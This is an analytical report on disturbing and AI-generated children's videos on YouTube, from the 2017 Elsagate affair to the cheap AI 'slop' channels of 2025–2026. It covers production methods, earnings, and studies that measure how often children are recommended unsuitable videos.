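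The Reddit investigation also suggests that people were involved in making the videos. Participants identified the software behind some of them as CrazyTalk Animator, a commercial program for animating ready-made characters, and Boing Boing found this credible. The program saves a lot of drawing, but someone still has to choose the characters and decide what happens to them. None of these accounts identifies a program that produced finished videos without people.

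Elsewhere in the essay, Bridle admitted that it was impossible to tell where the automation stopped. In *How Peppa Pig became a video nightmare for children*, Bridle again distinguished between videos that seemed to come from random title generators and the "so many others" that involved real people.

In *‘Disturbing’ children’s YouTube genres and the algorithmic uncanny*, screen studies lecturer Jessica Balanzategui analyses 54 news articles and opinion pieces and closely studies the two genres they discussed most. The paper offers an explanation for why so many observers thought machines were involved. Balanzategui uses "algorithmic uncanny" for features of theme and form that give reporters the impression that an algorithm helped make the videos. Repeated scenes, mismatched characters and ungrammatical titles look mechanical, but people also produce them when they copy whatever is popular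 as fast as they can.

The evidence best supports a division of labour in which people wrote, acted and animated, software reduced the repetitive work, and view counts largely determined which themes survived. Automation mattered most in selecting themes, because YouTube's ranking influenced what producers made next. People still had to do the rest, so every extra version took somebody's time, though generative AI later reduced how much.

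### Bought views and false comments

According to Bridle, a "huge number" of the videos were "essentially created by bots and viewed by bots, and even commented on by bots". Bridle's essay gives no measurement or investigation to support this. Bridle also accepted that many real children were watching the same videos over and over, which would inflate the view counts without any fraud.

The makers of Webs and Tiaras told Tubefilter that they had never used bots or any other method to increase their views, and that YouTube would have noticed if they had. That argument is reasonable for a channel among the five most-viewed in the world, but it is not strong, because YouTube missed much else on its children's channels at the time. YouTube has records that could settle the question, such as which accounts watched and from where, but has not published them. No outside investigator has shown that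 the channel bought views.

The evidence of artificial comments is better. The Awl found hundreds of positive comments under such videos from channels of the same type, apparently to attract clicks. A producer with several channels could write these by hand, without bots. Other comments were strings of random letters, which are harder to explain. Ada Derana's *Inside Elsagate* (2017), a reprint of an article in The Verge, suggested that bots might have posted them to manipulate the algorithm, while the makers of Toy Monster attributed them to toddlers. Both explanations could be true, for different videos. Some channels hid their likes, so outsiders could not check whether any had been bought.

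If bots did generate some of the views, a recommender that failed to filter out those views would have learned from them and suggested the videos to more real viewers. But bots are not needed to explain the rise of these videos, because children who replay videos and seldom skip what comes next would produce much of the same pattern.

### Why so many videos were disturbing

Some members of Reddit's Elsagate forum suspected a plan to harm children. One told The Verge that the purpose might be "mind control or behavior modification", but admitted having no evidence. Others noticed that videos repeated the colours red, blue, yellow, pink and green in that order, and wondered whether the sequence was a code. The Verge compared the forum with Pizzagate, a 2016 conspiracy theory about a nonexistent child-abuse ring.

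Most of the forum rejected the colour theory as too far-fetched, and its rules banned posts about paedophile rings. The moderator who spoke to The Verge said producers were simply using whatever attracted children and whatever YouTube would promote to them. Copying would also explain the order of the colours, since other producers had no reason to change it once one "Learn Colors" video did well.

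Trolling explains part of the rest. Common Sense Media's *What's the deal with disturbing YouTube videos* (2020) uses the term "YouTube Poop", an established style of mash-up on the site, for videos in which familiar characters suddenly swear or bleed. Bridle accepted that many of the violent Peppa Pig videos were parodies in the deliberately offensive style of internet forums. But a parodist has little reason to finish with a "Learn Colours" dance, as the dentist video does, and Bridle doubted that trolls could account for so many videos.

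Bridle's main argument was that a system can produce disturbing results that nobody intended. Bridle compared YouTube to online shops that offered T-shirts for sale with slogans such as "Keep Calm and Knife Her". The sellers had used a program to generate slogans from an unchecked list of words, and the shirts may have existed only as pictures on a website. In Bridle's view, YouTube worked in a similar way. It paid for views, and producers tried vast numbers of combinations to get them. No one could check all the results, so some would be horrible and children would see them. Bridle concluded that "the system is complicit in the abuse", and that YouTube and Google were responsible whether or not any producer meant harm.

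The comparison fits the "Wrong Heads" videos better than the costume skits. A program can put a verb into a slogan by accident, but a scene in which an actor sticks a giant syringe into Elsa has to be planned. In the skits, the spread of such scenes would be the unplanned part. One producer tries a syringe, the video does well, and others add syringes without asking why it worked.

Small children find it funny when something unexpected happens, such as an adult wearing a nappy or a wholesome character turning evil, according to an article in The Conversation. An earlier article in The Verge noted that the skits often dealt with urination, pregnancy and injections, which can both fascinate and frighten small children. *In an age of Elsa/Spider-Man romantic mash ups* (Balanzategui, 2019) treats syringes and head swapping as popular images in children's genres that began on YouTube, alongside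 "bad baby" videos and romances between Elsa and Spider-Man. On this reading, much of what looked like madness or malice to adults was a set of conventions they had never encountered.

Selection for views explains the volume and repetition of these videos much better than their cruelty. Tubefilter found that the milder skits drew far more views than most of the sexual or scatological ones, so producers guided only by views would have made their videos milder. Some of the worst videos were probably failed experiments that stayed online because leaving them up had no downside. Others came from people who enjoyed going too far, such as the prank-channel creators who had moved into the genre.

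Bridle briefly considered a darker motive than advertising revenue, because the imitations of Toy Freaks seemed to take more work than advertising could pay for. The known businesses make this unlikely, since costumes were cheap, studios could reuse their animations, and successful channels had billions of views. The description of Bridle's later TED talk, *The nightmare videos of children's YouTube* (2018), gave advertising revenue as the motive.

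Garlen and Hembruff think Bridle's larger warning of a "new Dark Age" is alarmist, and compare the reaction with earlier panics over cinema and television. But they agree with Bridle that people lack good ways to describe how children's media now work. Critics can exaggerate how many children saw the worst videos, or how badly those videos affected them, and still be right about why producers made so many.

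## What generative AI changed in production

In 2017, a small studio with ready-made cartoon characters could finish several nursery-rhyme videos a week. By the end of 2025, one person could make such a video in minutes. Bloomberg's *YouTube Creators Find a New Consumer for AI Slop* (2025) describes how Monique Hinton, a YouTuber with more than a million followers, showed viewers the process. She asked ChatGPT for "simple, repetitive" children's lyrics with nonsense words such as "la la" and "clap clap", put the results into an AI video generator, and minutes later had a colourful animation of smiling children, animals and shapes dancing.

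Producers can also automate the remaining steps. 张 describes a process in which a language model writes the script, other programs generate the pictures, voices and music, and another uploads the result. Sullivan reported in *AI ‘Slop’ Is Flooding Children’s Media. Parents Should Be Very Alarmed* (2026) that some producers also use AI to come up with themes. A producer can now connect several programs once and let them run, whereas nobody covering Elsagate identified a program that made finished children's videos without people.

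Many producers still do part of the work themselves. Mark Lawrence I Garilao, a 21-year-old computer science student in the Philippines, makes clips about a cartoon kitten and its exasperated father. He makes up the stories, creates the characters with ChatGPT, animates them with the AI program KlingAI, and edits the result. Each clip takes one or two hours, according to Michigan Public's *'AI slop' videos may be annoying, but they're racking up views*.

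*Slop for Kids* (Mintz and Bozzi, 2025) found a similar range among children's videos published between 2022 and 2024. Some were entirely AI-generated, while others used AI only for elements such as backgrounds. Most of the videos set AI visuals to nursery rhymes or lullabies, but there were also alphabet and astronomy lessons, and religious videos for Christian and Muslim audiences. According to the paper, YouTube itself offers AI features that suggest topics, write scripts and create whole videos.

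### Thousands of videos per channel

The clearest figures on output come from *5 Kinds of "Educational" AI Slop to Watch Out For*, by Carla Engelbrecht, who has made children's media for Netflix, Sesame Street and PBS Kids. She looked up the statistics that YouTube displays for four channels, all opened in August 2025. The last column is views divided by videos.

| Channel | Opened | Videos | Views | Views per video |
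|---|---|---|---|---|
| JoJoFunland | 5 August | 7,770 | 3.1 million | 400 |
| Animals Tots | 1 August | 7,860 | 2.3 million | 290 |
| LalaloonyTV | 6 August | 4,053 | 1.5 million | 370 |
| Bright Tunes | 24 August | 3,463 | 680,000 | 200 |

By 20 January 2026, JoJoFunland had posted an average of 46 videos a day, or about one every half hour. If each had taken an hour to make, as Garilao's quickest clips do, that would have been 46 hours of work a day, so either a team made them or, more likely, software did nearly everything. By March the channel had more than 10,000 videos, according to Sullivan, while Sesame Street had published about 3,900 in its 20 years on YouTube.

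The Spanish newspaper El País found a channel of traffic-safety cartoons for children that had posted more than 4,000 videos since opening on 5 April 2025, according to 张's May 2026 summary of the investigation. That is about ten a day. Other accounts had posted more than 60 videos within days, each over ten minutes long, so mass production is not limited to Shorts.

Large catalogues existed before generative AI. One of the surprise-egg channels that Bridle described in 2017 had 4,426 videos. At its average rate, JoJoFunland would have needed just over three months to make as many.

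Hardly anyone watches most of these videos. But JoJoFunland's "Vroom Vroom! Car Ride Song" had almost 50,000 views after five months, more than 100 times the channel's average. In it, animated children ride without seatbelts and sing that green means "right".

### The views a cheap video needs

A video breaks even when its advertising income equals what it cost to make:

views needed = 1,000 × cost per video / income per thousand views

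At an illustrative $1 per thousand views, a $200 video needs 200,000 views and a $1 video needs 1,000.

The difference matters most when a few videos get nearly all the views. Suppose 1 video in 100 gets 300,000 views and the rest get 100 each. The average video then gets about 3,100 views and earns about $3.10. A producer with $2,000 could make ten videos at $200 each or 2,000 at $1 each.

| | Ten $200 videos | 2,000 $1 videos |
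|---|---|---|
| Expected number of hits | 0.1 | 20 |
| Chance of no hit at all | 90% | Almost zero |
| Expected income | $31 | $6,198 |
| Expected profit or loss | −$1,969 | +$4,198 |

The 20 hits bring in 97% of the cheap videos' income. The other 1,980 videos lose money, but only about 90 cents each.

A $200 video ought to be better, and so more likely to catch on, but with these numbers two out of three would have to be hits for the producer to break even. The calculation also treats each video's success as independent, which is too favourable to a producer who posts 2,000 versions of the same song.

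Some people teach this strategy openly. In Brookings' panel discussion *Behind the Screen* (2026), Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician who studies children's use of YouTube, described tutorials that tell people to make such videos "at scale and something will trend". Producers also test different thumbnails, characters and images and keep the combinations that get the most views, according to 张. Producers in 2017 did much the same, but each attempt cost them more.

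Mintz and Bozzi found a similarly uneven audience. The median AI video in their samples had around 2,500 views, even after they excluded the least-watched videos. One video, a version of the Brazilian lullaby "Boi da cara preta", had 39 million. The other videos on its channel looked very different. At $1 per thousand views, the median video would earn $2.50 and the lullaby $39,000.

The most successful AI channels, however, are not necessarily the ones that post the most. Bandar Apna Dost, an Indian channel for a general audience, had 2.07 billion views with just over 500 videos, mostly about a realistic monkey in human situations, according to Kapwing's *AI Slop Report*. Three Minutes Wisdom, a South Korean channel whose videos typically show cute pets defeating wild animals, had almost as many views with only 140 videos. Bandar Apna Dost averaged about 4 million views per video and Three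 Minutes Wisdom about 14 million, compared with 400 views per video for JoJoFunland.

Many of the monkey videos are variations on the same situation. Posting thousands of different videos may help a producer find a hit, but making more videos like that hit probably pays better. Garilao's best month was May 2025, when he added characters from "Italian brainrot", a popular set of AI-generated figures that includes a shark in Nike shoes. He earned $9,000 that month, more than he expects to make in a year in his first job.

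### What the producers earn

Apart from a few accounts like Garilao's, there is little direct evidence of what AI videos earn, and none of the estimates gives a measured rate for children's videos. Rachel Franz of Fairplay, the advocacy group behind the April 2026 letter, said at the Brookings discussion that videos with the "made for kids" label earn less because they cannot carry personalized advertising. She did not say how much less. YouTube also pays for Shorts under a separate scheme, so no single rate would fit every video.

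The figures that journalists quote most often come from Kapwing, a company that sells video-editing software. In October 2025 it reviewed the 100 top trending channels in each country, about 15,000 in all, and classified 278 as AI slop. Together these had 63 billion views, 221 million subscribers and an estimated income of $117 million a year, according to Daily Dot's *Make it stop*.

These totals are for AI slop in general, not for children's videos. Several of the largest channels show *Dragon Ball* cartoons, quizzes about Jesus, or the monkey and pets described above. Kapwing did not see any payments. It took the middle of each income range estimated by Social Blade, a website that essentially multiplies view counts by an assumed rate. Kapwing's figure of $4.25 million a year for Bandar Apna Dost works out at about $2 per thousand views. The estimates are too high for any channel that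 YouTube does not pay.

Kapwing also drew its sample from each country's top 100 channels, which left out channels that had failed. The 278 channels averaged about 227 million views each, more than 70 times JoJoFunland's total in January.

In 2024, dozens of tutorials advertised earnings of $7,300 a month from AI videos for children, according to Passionfruit's *Cocomelon Ripoffs Are Targeting Kids*. At $1 per thousand views, earning that much would take 7.3 million views a month, while JoJoFunland was getting fewer than 600,000. At the same rate of pay, its 7,770 videos would have earned about $3,100 in five and a half months, or about 40 cents each, so the channel would have lost money if they had cost more than that to make.

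YouTube responded to Bloomberg's findings by saying that mass-producing low-quality content "is not a viable business strategy" on the site because its systems penalize such spam. The low view counts of Engelbrecht's four channels fit this claim. Garilao's income does not contradict it, since he makes only one or two clips a day. But even if most mass producers lose money, new ones will keep trying as long as a few visibly succeed and starting costs so little.

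### Anonymous channels, teachers and a Google-backed studio

Many of the people who make these videos are impossible to identify. They run what the trade calls faceless channels, on which the maker never appears. Sierra Boone, who produces a children's programme with human presenters and crew, told Sullivan that some of the videos come from abroad but plenty are made by Americans trying to "make a quick buck".

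Syeda Jaria Hassan, the former Montessori teacher who defended her work to The New York Times, lives in Sargodha, Pakistan. Lajka's *How generated AI videos are distorting your child's YouTube feed* reports that she taught herself to use the AI programs Runway and Google's Whisk, and makes sing-along animal videos for her channel, Suno Kids TV. A repost of the article by Visit in Rajasthan, *How A.I.-Generated Videos Are Distorting Your Child's YouTube Feed*, includes a longer excerpt of her interview. Hassan would not give her income, but said that good view counts bring "a nice living". She also said that former pupils to whom she had shown some of the videos quickly learned letters, sounds and spellings.

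This was not a controlled test, and Hassan had taught children aged four to eight, who are older than the toddlers many AI channels target. Still, her account suggests that she thinks about her audience. A producer can care about teaching children and depend on view counts as much as other producers do.

Hinton belongs to another group, those who teach the method. She reportedly claimed that such videos could earn hundreds of dollars a day. Gizmodo's *YouTubers Are Making AI Slop for Babies* was sceptical, arguing that anyone with such a profitable method would use it rather than teach it. This is a good reason to doubt the figure, though a person can do both. Tutorials also attract their own viewers. One that promised "many millionaires" had more than 335,000 views, according to Sullivan. Tang and Wikström, media researchers at Queensland University of Technology, describe a growing industry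 that teaches people to make money from cheap AI content of all kinds.

Mintz and Bozzi came across this industry while looking for children's videos. They searched YouTube for videos that mentioned both AI and children, and found 9,277 in English and 7,624 in Portuguese. Based on their tags and keywords, 676 English and 585 Portuguese videos appeared to be tutorials. To find videos for children, they filtered the results by features such as the "made for kids" label, then checked the remaining 522 by hand. They judged 194 English and 34 Portuguese videos to be AI-generated.

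The search would have missed many children's videos, because many of their producers don't mention AI, whereas tutorials normally do. The results therefore don't show that there are more tutorials than children's videos. 张, apparently referring to this study, writes that some channels both publish children's videos in bulk and teach others to make them. That would be unsurprising, but Mintz and Bozzi, who found both kinds of video, don't say whether the same channels made them.

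Animaj, a studio at the expensive end of the market, buys the rights to well-known children's characters. In March, Animaj (2026) announced an investment from Google's AI Futures Fund, early access to Google's most advanced generative models and direct collaboration with Google's teams. Google put in $1 million, according to Gizmodo's *Google Invests $1 Million in Company That Makes AI YouTube Videos*. Franz told Fortune that YouTube was "investing in harming babies through its purchase of Animaj", though the announced deal was an investment, not a purchase. Fairplay wants YouTube to stop all investment in AI-generated content for children.

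Animaj argues that its method has little in common with slop. Its animators use AI to turn sketches into poses and to fill in the movement between them. An episode takes just under five weeks from concept to release, which the studio says is about four times faster than traditional animation. Tubefilter's *Google backs Animaj to make high-quality animated content at record speed* (2026) said the company had worked hard to earn trust in a business full of "dodgy videos".

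The economics support part of this argument, because a studio that spends weeks on an episode cannot afford thousands of failures and has valuable characters to protect. But Animaj also chooses what to make by studying what its 242 million monthly viewers watch on YouTube, and calls this data its "creative compass". Its announcement contains no evidence on what children learn from the resulting videos.

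At the Brookings discussion, David Lowenstein, a former PBS Kids executive, said that what matters is whether people design a video around children's development or around algorithms, rather than whether they use AI. PBS Kids tests unfinished programmes on children and changes whatever confuses them. By that standard, being made quickly or by human animators is not enough to show that a video is good for a child.

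### Gore without animators

The AI cartoons of mutilated Minions and cats that Wired described in 2025 are the closest successors to the disturbing cartoons of 2017. Back then, someone had to animate or act out each gruesome scene, and that work made Bridle wonder about motives other than money. With a video generator, a gruesome scene takes no more work than a harmless one, so it is harder to infer the motive from the effort behind a video.

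Frightening videos can also be very popular. "Baby Anna and Dinosaur at the Window", in which dinosaurs frighten a baby to the tune of a lullaby, had almost 21 million views within two weeks, according to Engelbrecht. One dinosaur looks like the Joker and another like Captain America. Borrowed characters still help videos get views, and AI has made them easier to borrow. Another channel distorted the colours and stretched the frames of videos from the popular children's channel Cocomelon, presumably to get past YouTube's copyright detection. One of these videos had 3.1 million views.

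Other disturbing scenes look like accidents. Engelbrecht found an alphabet video, with only 790 views, in which "J is for Jelly" is illustrated with realistic footage of a woman pulling a banknote out of jelly with her teeth. The same footage appears in at least one other alphabet video, so Engelbrecht thinks it came from a stock library where someone had tagged it "jelly". Bridle's comparison with computer-generated T-shirt slogans fits this video much better than it fitted the acted scenes of 2017.

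The gore continued in 2026 with new characters. Researchers writing for the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET, 2026) described AI videos in which cartoon fruit and vegetables tear their enemies apart until the organs come out. Bright colours and a Pixar-like style soften the cruelty. The researchers also found many users posting fruit and vegetable videos that borrowed the imagery of drug cartels, jihadist groups and the extreme right. These videos look like children's cartoons, but it is not clear how many children see them.

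## How often children were led to these videos

View counts don't show how viewers reached a video or how old they were. To find out how often YouTube led children to unsuitable videos, outsiders have mostly had to imitate a child using the site. They search for a cartoon or open a new account, follow the recommendations and count what appears. Their results range from about 1% to more than 40%, largely because they counted different things.

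### A simulated toddler

In *Disturbed YouTube for Kids*, Papadamou, Papasavva and colleagues (2019) made the most thorough attempt from the Elsagate period to measure how often children were led to these videos. They apparently collected their videos in late 2018, a year after YouTube's purge. For one set, they took 64 search terms from video titles on Reddit's Elsagate forum, such as "frozen elsa spiderman pranks", and kept the first 30 results for each, then added videos from 33 channels that forum members had complained about. For a second set, they used 83 terms from a forum about ordinary cartoons, such as "tom and jerry episode". They also gathered random and popular videos for comparison. From each video they followed YouTube's top ten recommendations for up to three steps, which gave them more than 800,000 videos.

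Two of the researchers and one student from a group of 76 then labelled each video in a sample of about 5,000. A video was "disturbing" if it was aimed at children aged one to five but contained things like sexual hints, screaming, injections or frightening characters. "Restricted" videos were unsuitable for anyone under 17 but not aimed at toddlers. The rest were either suitable for toddlers or irrelevant to them, such as music videos. The researchers dropped the 4% of videos on which all three labellers disagreed, leaving 4,797, of which 929 were disturbing.

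A toddler video counted as disturbing if it would have received even a PG rating as a film, so the 929 include much milder material than the Peppa Pig dentist video. The labellers agreed only moderately, scoring 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

In the Elsagate set, 78.6% of the labelled videos with "Peppa" in the title were disturbing, as were 62.5% of those with "Elsa". These shares are high because the search terms came from a forum that collected such videos, so they are a poor guide to Peppa Pig videos in general. More importantly, suitable videos used the same names in their titles and the same tags, such as "cartoon", "Disney" and "kid". Some of the disturbing videos were in YouTube's Education category. A parent or a program could not reliably tell disturbing videos from suitable ones by the words alone.

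To judge the remaining videos, Papadamou and colleagues trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. One part processed the title, another the tags, and a third the thumbnail, using a network already trained to recognize objects in photographs. A fourth part processed figures such as the video's length, views and likes. A final network combined the outputs into a probability for each category. The classifier did not analyze the video itself, so it could misclassify an inappropriate video that had an innocent title and thumbnail, which also misled parents.

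With four categories, the classifier was right only 64.0% of the time, and it did almost as well using the thumbnail alone (63.6%). The researchers therefore merged the categories into two, counting suitable and irrelevant videos as "appropriate" and disturbing and restricted ones as "inappropriate". Accuracy rose to 84.3%, compared with 71.9% for calling every video appropriate.

They then simulated a toddler who clicks at random. For each search term, a program chose one of YouTube's top ten results, then one of that video's recommendations, and so on for ten steps, while the classifier judged every video. The program did this 100 times per term. The researchers also tested the Elsagate terms after removing every word on a list of inappropriate words, so that the search terms themselves would not prompt inappropriate results.

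At least one inappropriate video turned up in 3.5% of the walks from these cleaned-up Elsagate terms, and in 1.3% of the walks from the ordinary cartoon terms. The paper's introduction gives only the 3.5%, as the risk after a "toddler-appropriate keyword search (e.g., Peppa Pig)", without distinguishing the two sets of terms. When the researchers grouped the terms by subject, the figure was 3.2% for Elsa and Spider-Man, 2.9% for Peppa Pig, 1.0% for Finger Family and 0.5% for a group of other cartoons.

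The two headline figures apply to different children. Even without the rude words, the Elsagate terms name the characters and combinations that producers of disturbing videos favoured, so the figure based on them better fits a child who already likes costume skits. The 1.3% figure is closer to the risk for a child whose parent has typed "Tom and Jerry".

Most of the inappropriate videos appeared at the beginning of the walks, many at the first step, so the simulated toddler did not drift towards worse and worse material. In the Elsagate set, 0.6% of the recommendations on appropriate videos led to inappropriate ones, compared with 3.3% of those on inappropriate videos. The next click was therefore about five times as likely to lead to an inappropriate video if the child was already watching one, but 97% of the recommendations on inappropriate videos still led to something the classifier considered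 appropriate.

Other researchers have had mixed results. *Systematic review: YouTube recommendations and problematic content* (Yesilada and Lewandowsky, 2022) covers four studies of recommendations that lead to videos unsafe for children. One found that links from safe to unsafe videos were rare but links between unsafe videos were common. In another, the most inappropriate videos were ten clicks away. Stöcker and Preuss, who also simulated viewers, largely blamed autoplay and considered the unsuitable recommendations an unintended side effect.

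Papadamou and colleagues simulated a toddler who clicked at random, but autoplay would have chosen the next video for many real children, and others would have tapped the brightest thumbnail. The researchers also do not describe giving their simulated toddler a viewing history, which YouTube's recommender relies on heavily. It is hard to say whether this makes their figures too high or too low, because a history full of *Sesame Street* might have kept a child away from the worst videos, while one full of costume skits might have brought more of them.

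### How many the classifier missed

The figures are probably too low for another reason. Papadamou and colleagues manually checked all 338 videos the classifier had flagged in the walks, and 300 of the 176,619 it had passed as appropriate.

| Classifier's verdict | Videos | Share that were disturbing | Implied number of disturbing videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate | 338 | 84.6% | about 286 |
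| Appropriate | 176,619 | 1.6% | about 2,800 |

The 1.6% figure applies to a very large number of videos, and if it is correct, the classifier missed about ten disturbing videos for every one it caught. The paper nonetheless presents the figure as reassuring.

The estimate is rough because 1.6% of 300 is only about five videos. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 3.9% (a 95% confidence interval), or about 950 to 6,800 missed videos. Even at the low end, the classifier missed more than three times as many videos as it found.

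This seems inconsistent with the classifier's reported accuracy of 84.3% and recall of 89% (the share of inappropriate videos it identifies). But the researchers measured both on the hand-labelled sample, in which more than a quarter of the videos were inappropriate and many were typical Elsagate productions. Inappropriate videos were much rarer on the walks, where the classifier flagged only 0.2% of all videos, and they were probably less typical.

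A rough calculation shows how much the missed videos could matter. If each walk has ten videos and disturbing ones are spread evenly across the walks, the 286 that the classifier caught would appear in about 1.6% of walks, which fits the published results. Adding the 2,800 it missed raises the figure to about 16%, with a range from 7% to 33%. The true number is probably lower, since disturbing videos tend to link to one another and would bunch together in fewer walks. The check of 300 videos also covered all the walks together, so it can't be used to correct the 3.5% and 1.3% figures separately.

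The hand-labelled sample also suggests an undercount. Of 961 labelled videos in the ordinary cartoon set, which the researchers drew from search results, 47 (4.9%) were disturbing. If the top results were no better than the rest, about one walk in twenty would have started on a disturbing video, before the toddler had followed any recommendations. Yet the classifier found something inappropriate in only 1.3% of complete walks from the same search terms. The comparison isn't exact, because the sample came from the first 30 results and the walks started from the first ten, which may have been cleaner. But it does suggest that search alone brought children to some of these videos.

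By 10 May 2019, 20.5% of the videos that Papadamou and colleagues had labelled disturbing were no longer on YouTube. That figure includes videos that uploaders had deleted, and 9.65% of the suitable videos were gone too, so YouTube itself probably removed well under 20.5% of the disturbing ones. YouTube had age-restricted 6.9% of the disturbing videos still online.

On average, the disturbing videos dated from about October 2016, so many must have survived the purge at the end of 2017. But the 20.5% is a poor measure of the purge, because the researchers could not collect videos that YouTube had deleted in 2017.

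### Recommendations to older children

*Algorithmic Content Recommendations on a Video-Sharing Platform Used by Children*, a 2024 study by Radesky, Bridgewater and colleagues in the medical journal JAMA Network Open, examined what YouTube offers children aged six to eleven. At that age, many children choose their own videos and rarely watch those labelled "made for kids". In January 2022, a researcher used a new laptop, without logging in, to search for 12 terms popular with this age group, such as "Minecraft", "MrBeast" and "memes". After each video, the researcher saved the grid of 12 recommendations and used a random number to choose which to click. Saving 20 grids for each term produced 2,880 thumbnails.

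Trained students rated each thumbnail for six features, marking each feature they found as mildly or clearly present. They judged 44.6% of thumbnails to be creepy, bizarre or disturbing, but only 15.3% clearly so. For violence, danger and pranks, the figures were 40.6% and 9.7%. These categories include much that parents would not mind, such as the skeletons, monsters and lava that are common in Minecraft. The students did not watch the videos, and because thumbnails exist to attract clicks, they may well look more extreme than the videos themselves.

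The shares of creepy and violent thumbnails showed no significant trend over 20 steps of recommendations, although Radesky and colleagues had expected the recommendations to get worse. Garish design became slightly more common, and gender stereotypes became less common. The team suggests that such features were already too common at the start to increase much. Choosing recommendations at random may also have hidden an effect that would appear if a child always picked the scariest thumbnail.

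The paper compares its results with the 3.5% from the earlier walks, which it also attributes to searches such as "Peppa Pig". Radesky and colleagues see that low figure as a sign that platforms may have succeeded in filtering videos for the youngest viewers. The classifier missed many videos, which weakens this interpretation, but it is still plausible that YouTube filters toddler videos more strictly than videos about games.

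In *Catching Dark Signals in Algorithms* (2025), Xue, Nishimine and colleagues analysed 4,492 short videos that TikTok, Instagram Reels and YouTube Shorts had recommended to 396 invented profiles in April and May 2023. Some profiles represented eight-year-olds and the rest sixteen-year-olds, including some supposedly struggling with their mental health, but none represented a toddler. Coders marked 719 of the videos as clearly intended for children, and 259 of these, or 36%, as unsafe.

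"Unsafe" covered both content unsuitable for children under 13 and anything that might cause distress. Across the whole collection, the distressing clips included frightening animals, make-up influencers and displays of luxury lifestyles that can make viewers feel inadequate. Counting a clip as unsafe if a single coder thought so raised the total further. As a hypothetical example, if five people each independently flagged 5% of harmless clips by mistake, about 23% of harmless clips would get at least one flag. The same rule decided which clips were for children, so some of the 719 may not have been for children.

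### What two-year-olds watched

Researchers can avoid simulation by asking families what their children have watched. For *YouTube Viewing and Content Quality in Toddlers* (2026), Woods, McClure and colleagues recruited 361 parents of two-year-olds in the American Midwest. About 72% of the children watched YouTube or YouTube Kids at least occasionally. Where they could, the researchers copied links to the last ten videos that a regular viewer had seen on the main site, collecting 1,032 videos that 158 children had watched between 2022 and 2024.

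Violence was so rare that the team dropped its plan to count it separately and instead rated how the characters behaved. Serious bad behaviour, which included violence and constant mocking or teasing, appeared in 5.7% of the videos the team could rate. Poor quality was much more common than frightening content. Half of the videos had no educational content, and 39% used flashing effects, pointless giggling and similar devices to hold attention. Songs were the most common type of video, followed by programmes made for television or streaming services.

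This is the best evidence on what real toddlers saw, and it makes regular viewing of horrific videos look unlikely. But it includes at most ten videos from each child, so a toddler who came across something terrible once a month would probably appear to have seen nothing wrong. The parents were also better educated than average, and some had switched off the viewing history or chose not to share it. Viewing histories also don't record how a child reached each video, so we can't tell whether YouTube or a parent chose it.

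The study has a gap in its data on YouTube Kids, because the app did not make viewing histories available until February 2025. The gap is fairly small in this sample, since only 20 of the toddlers regularly used only the app, compared with 175 who used only the main site. Papadamou and colleagues could not test the app either, because YouTube offers researchers no automated way to collect the app's videos.

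### AI videos in the Shorts feed

The New York Times also simulated a child's viewing for an investigation published in February 2026, this time to look for AI-generated videos. According to Lajka, the reporters opened videos from channels such as CoComelon, *Bluey* and Ms. Rachel in a private browser, then scrolled through the recommended Shorts for 15 minutes at a time, at different times of day over several weeks. To decide which videos were AI-generated, they looked for YouTube's label and for visual errors, and also used a detection program.

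In one 15-minute session that followed CoComelon's "Wheels on the Bus", more than 40% of the videos appeared to contain AI-generated visuals. This is the best-known result, but the article gives no share for the other sessions or for all the videos together, so readers cannot tell whether this session was typical or the worst of them.

One session is also a small sample. If each clip ran for 30 seconds, a 15-minute session would hold 30 clips. AI visuals in 13 of them would give 43%, with a plausible range of about 25% to 63%. Even this range assumes that the clips are independent, but the recommender responds to what a viewer has just watched, so one AI clip can lead to several more.

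Later accounts dropped these details. At the Brookings discussion in July, Rachel Franz of Fairplay said that 40% of the videos recommended after popular preschool shows "like Cocomelon" contained AI-generated content, and that AI slop was becoming "a default viewing experience". Futurism's *Shorts™ Circuit* described the session correctly but concluded that YouTube's algorithm "seems astoundingly eager to recommend AI slop". Fortune wrote that the newspaper had found such videos "embedded throughout YouTube Kids". The reporters said that AI videos were easy to find in the Kids app, and gave YouTube three examples, but they measured the 40% in the Shorts feed on the main site.

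Kapwing, the video-editing company that estimated the income of AI channels, ran a simpler test in October 2025. It opened a new YouTube account and recorded the first 500 Shorts that appeared. The first 16 included neither AI slop nor "brainrot", the company's word for compulsive, nonsensical videos. Of the 500, Kapwing counted 104 as AI-generated (21%) and 165 as brainrot (33%). Kapwing did not set up the account to look like a child's or start from a children's video. It said only Google could tell whether the result reflected the algorithm or simply the number of such videos that people upload.

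This result was also overstated in LA School Report, which reported that about 21% of "YouTube's feed" consists of low-quality AI videos. YouTube has no single feed that such a percentage could describe, because it chooses different videos for each viewer.

For *The TikTok AI Slop Report*, Kapwing repeated the test on a new TikTok account in May 2026 and counted 294 of the first 500 videos (59%) as AI slop. The company separately checked 2,000 videos on the pages for popular children's hashtags and classified 57.4% as AI slop. Under #cartoonkids, only three of 100 videos were made by people. Kapwing did not test what TikTok serves to a child, although the report opens by saying that nearly 60% of the TikToks "served to new users and children" are slop. The hashtag pages show what uploaders have labelled as children's videos.

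### Why the percentages do not show a trend

As the table shows, the differences between these results are not enough to conclude that children's recommendations have become many times worse since 2019.

| Source | Period | Viewer | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papadamou and colleagues | 2018–2019 | Simulated toddler | Disturbing or adult videos | 1.3% or 3.5% of ten-step walks |
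| Radesky and colleagues | January 2022 | Simulated child of 6 to 11 | Creepy or disturbing thumbnails | 44.6% of thumbnails |
| Woods and colleagues | 2022–2024 | Real two-year-olds | Seriously bad behaviour by characters | 5.7% of rated videos |
| Xue and colleagues | April–May 2023 | Profiles aged 8 and 16 | Unsuitable or distressing clips | 36% of clips meant for children |
| Kapwing, YouTube | October 2025 | New user | AI-generated videos | 21% of 500 Shorts |
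| Lajka | Published February 2026 | Simulated CoComelon viewer | AI-generated visuals | More than 40% in one session |
| Kapwing, TikTok | May 2026 | New user | AI slop | 59% of 500 videos |

The 3.5% in the first row can't be compared directly with the 40%, because the first row counts ten-video walks and the others count individual videos or thumbnails. If 3.5% of walks contain at least one inappropriate video, and such videos are spread evenly, only about 0.36% of the individual videos are inappropriate.

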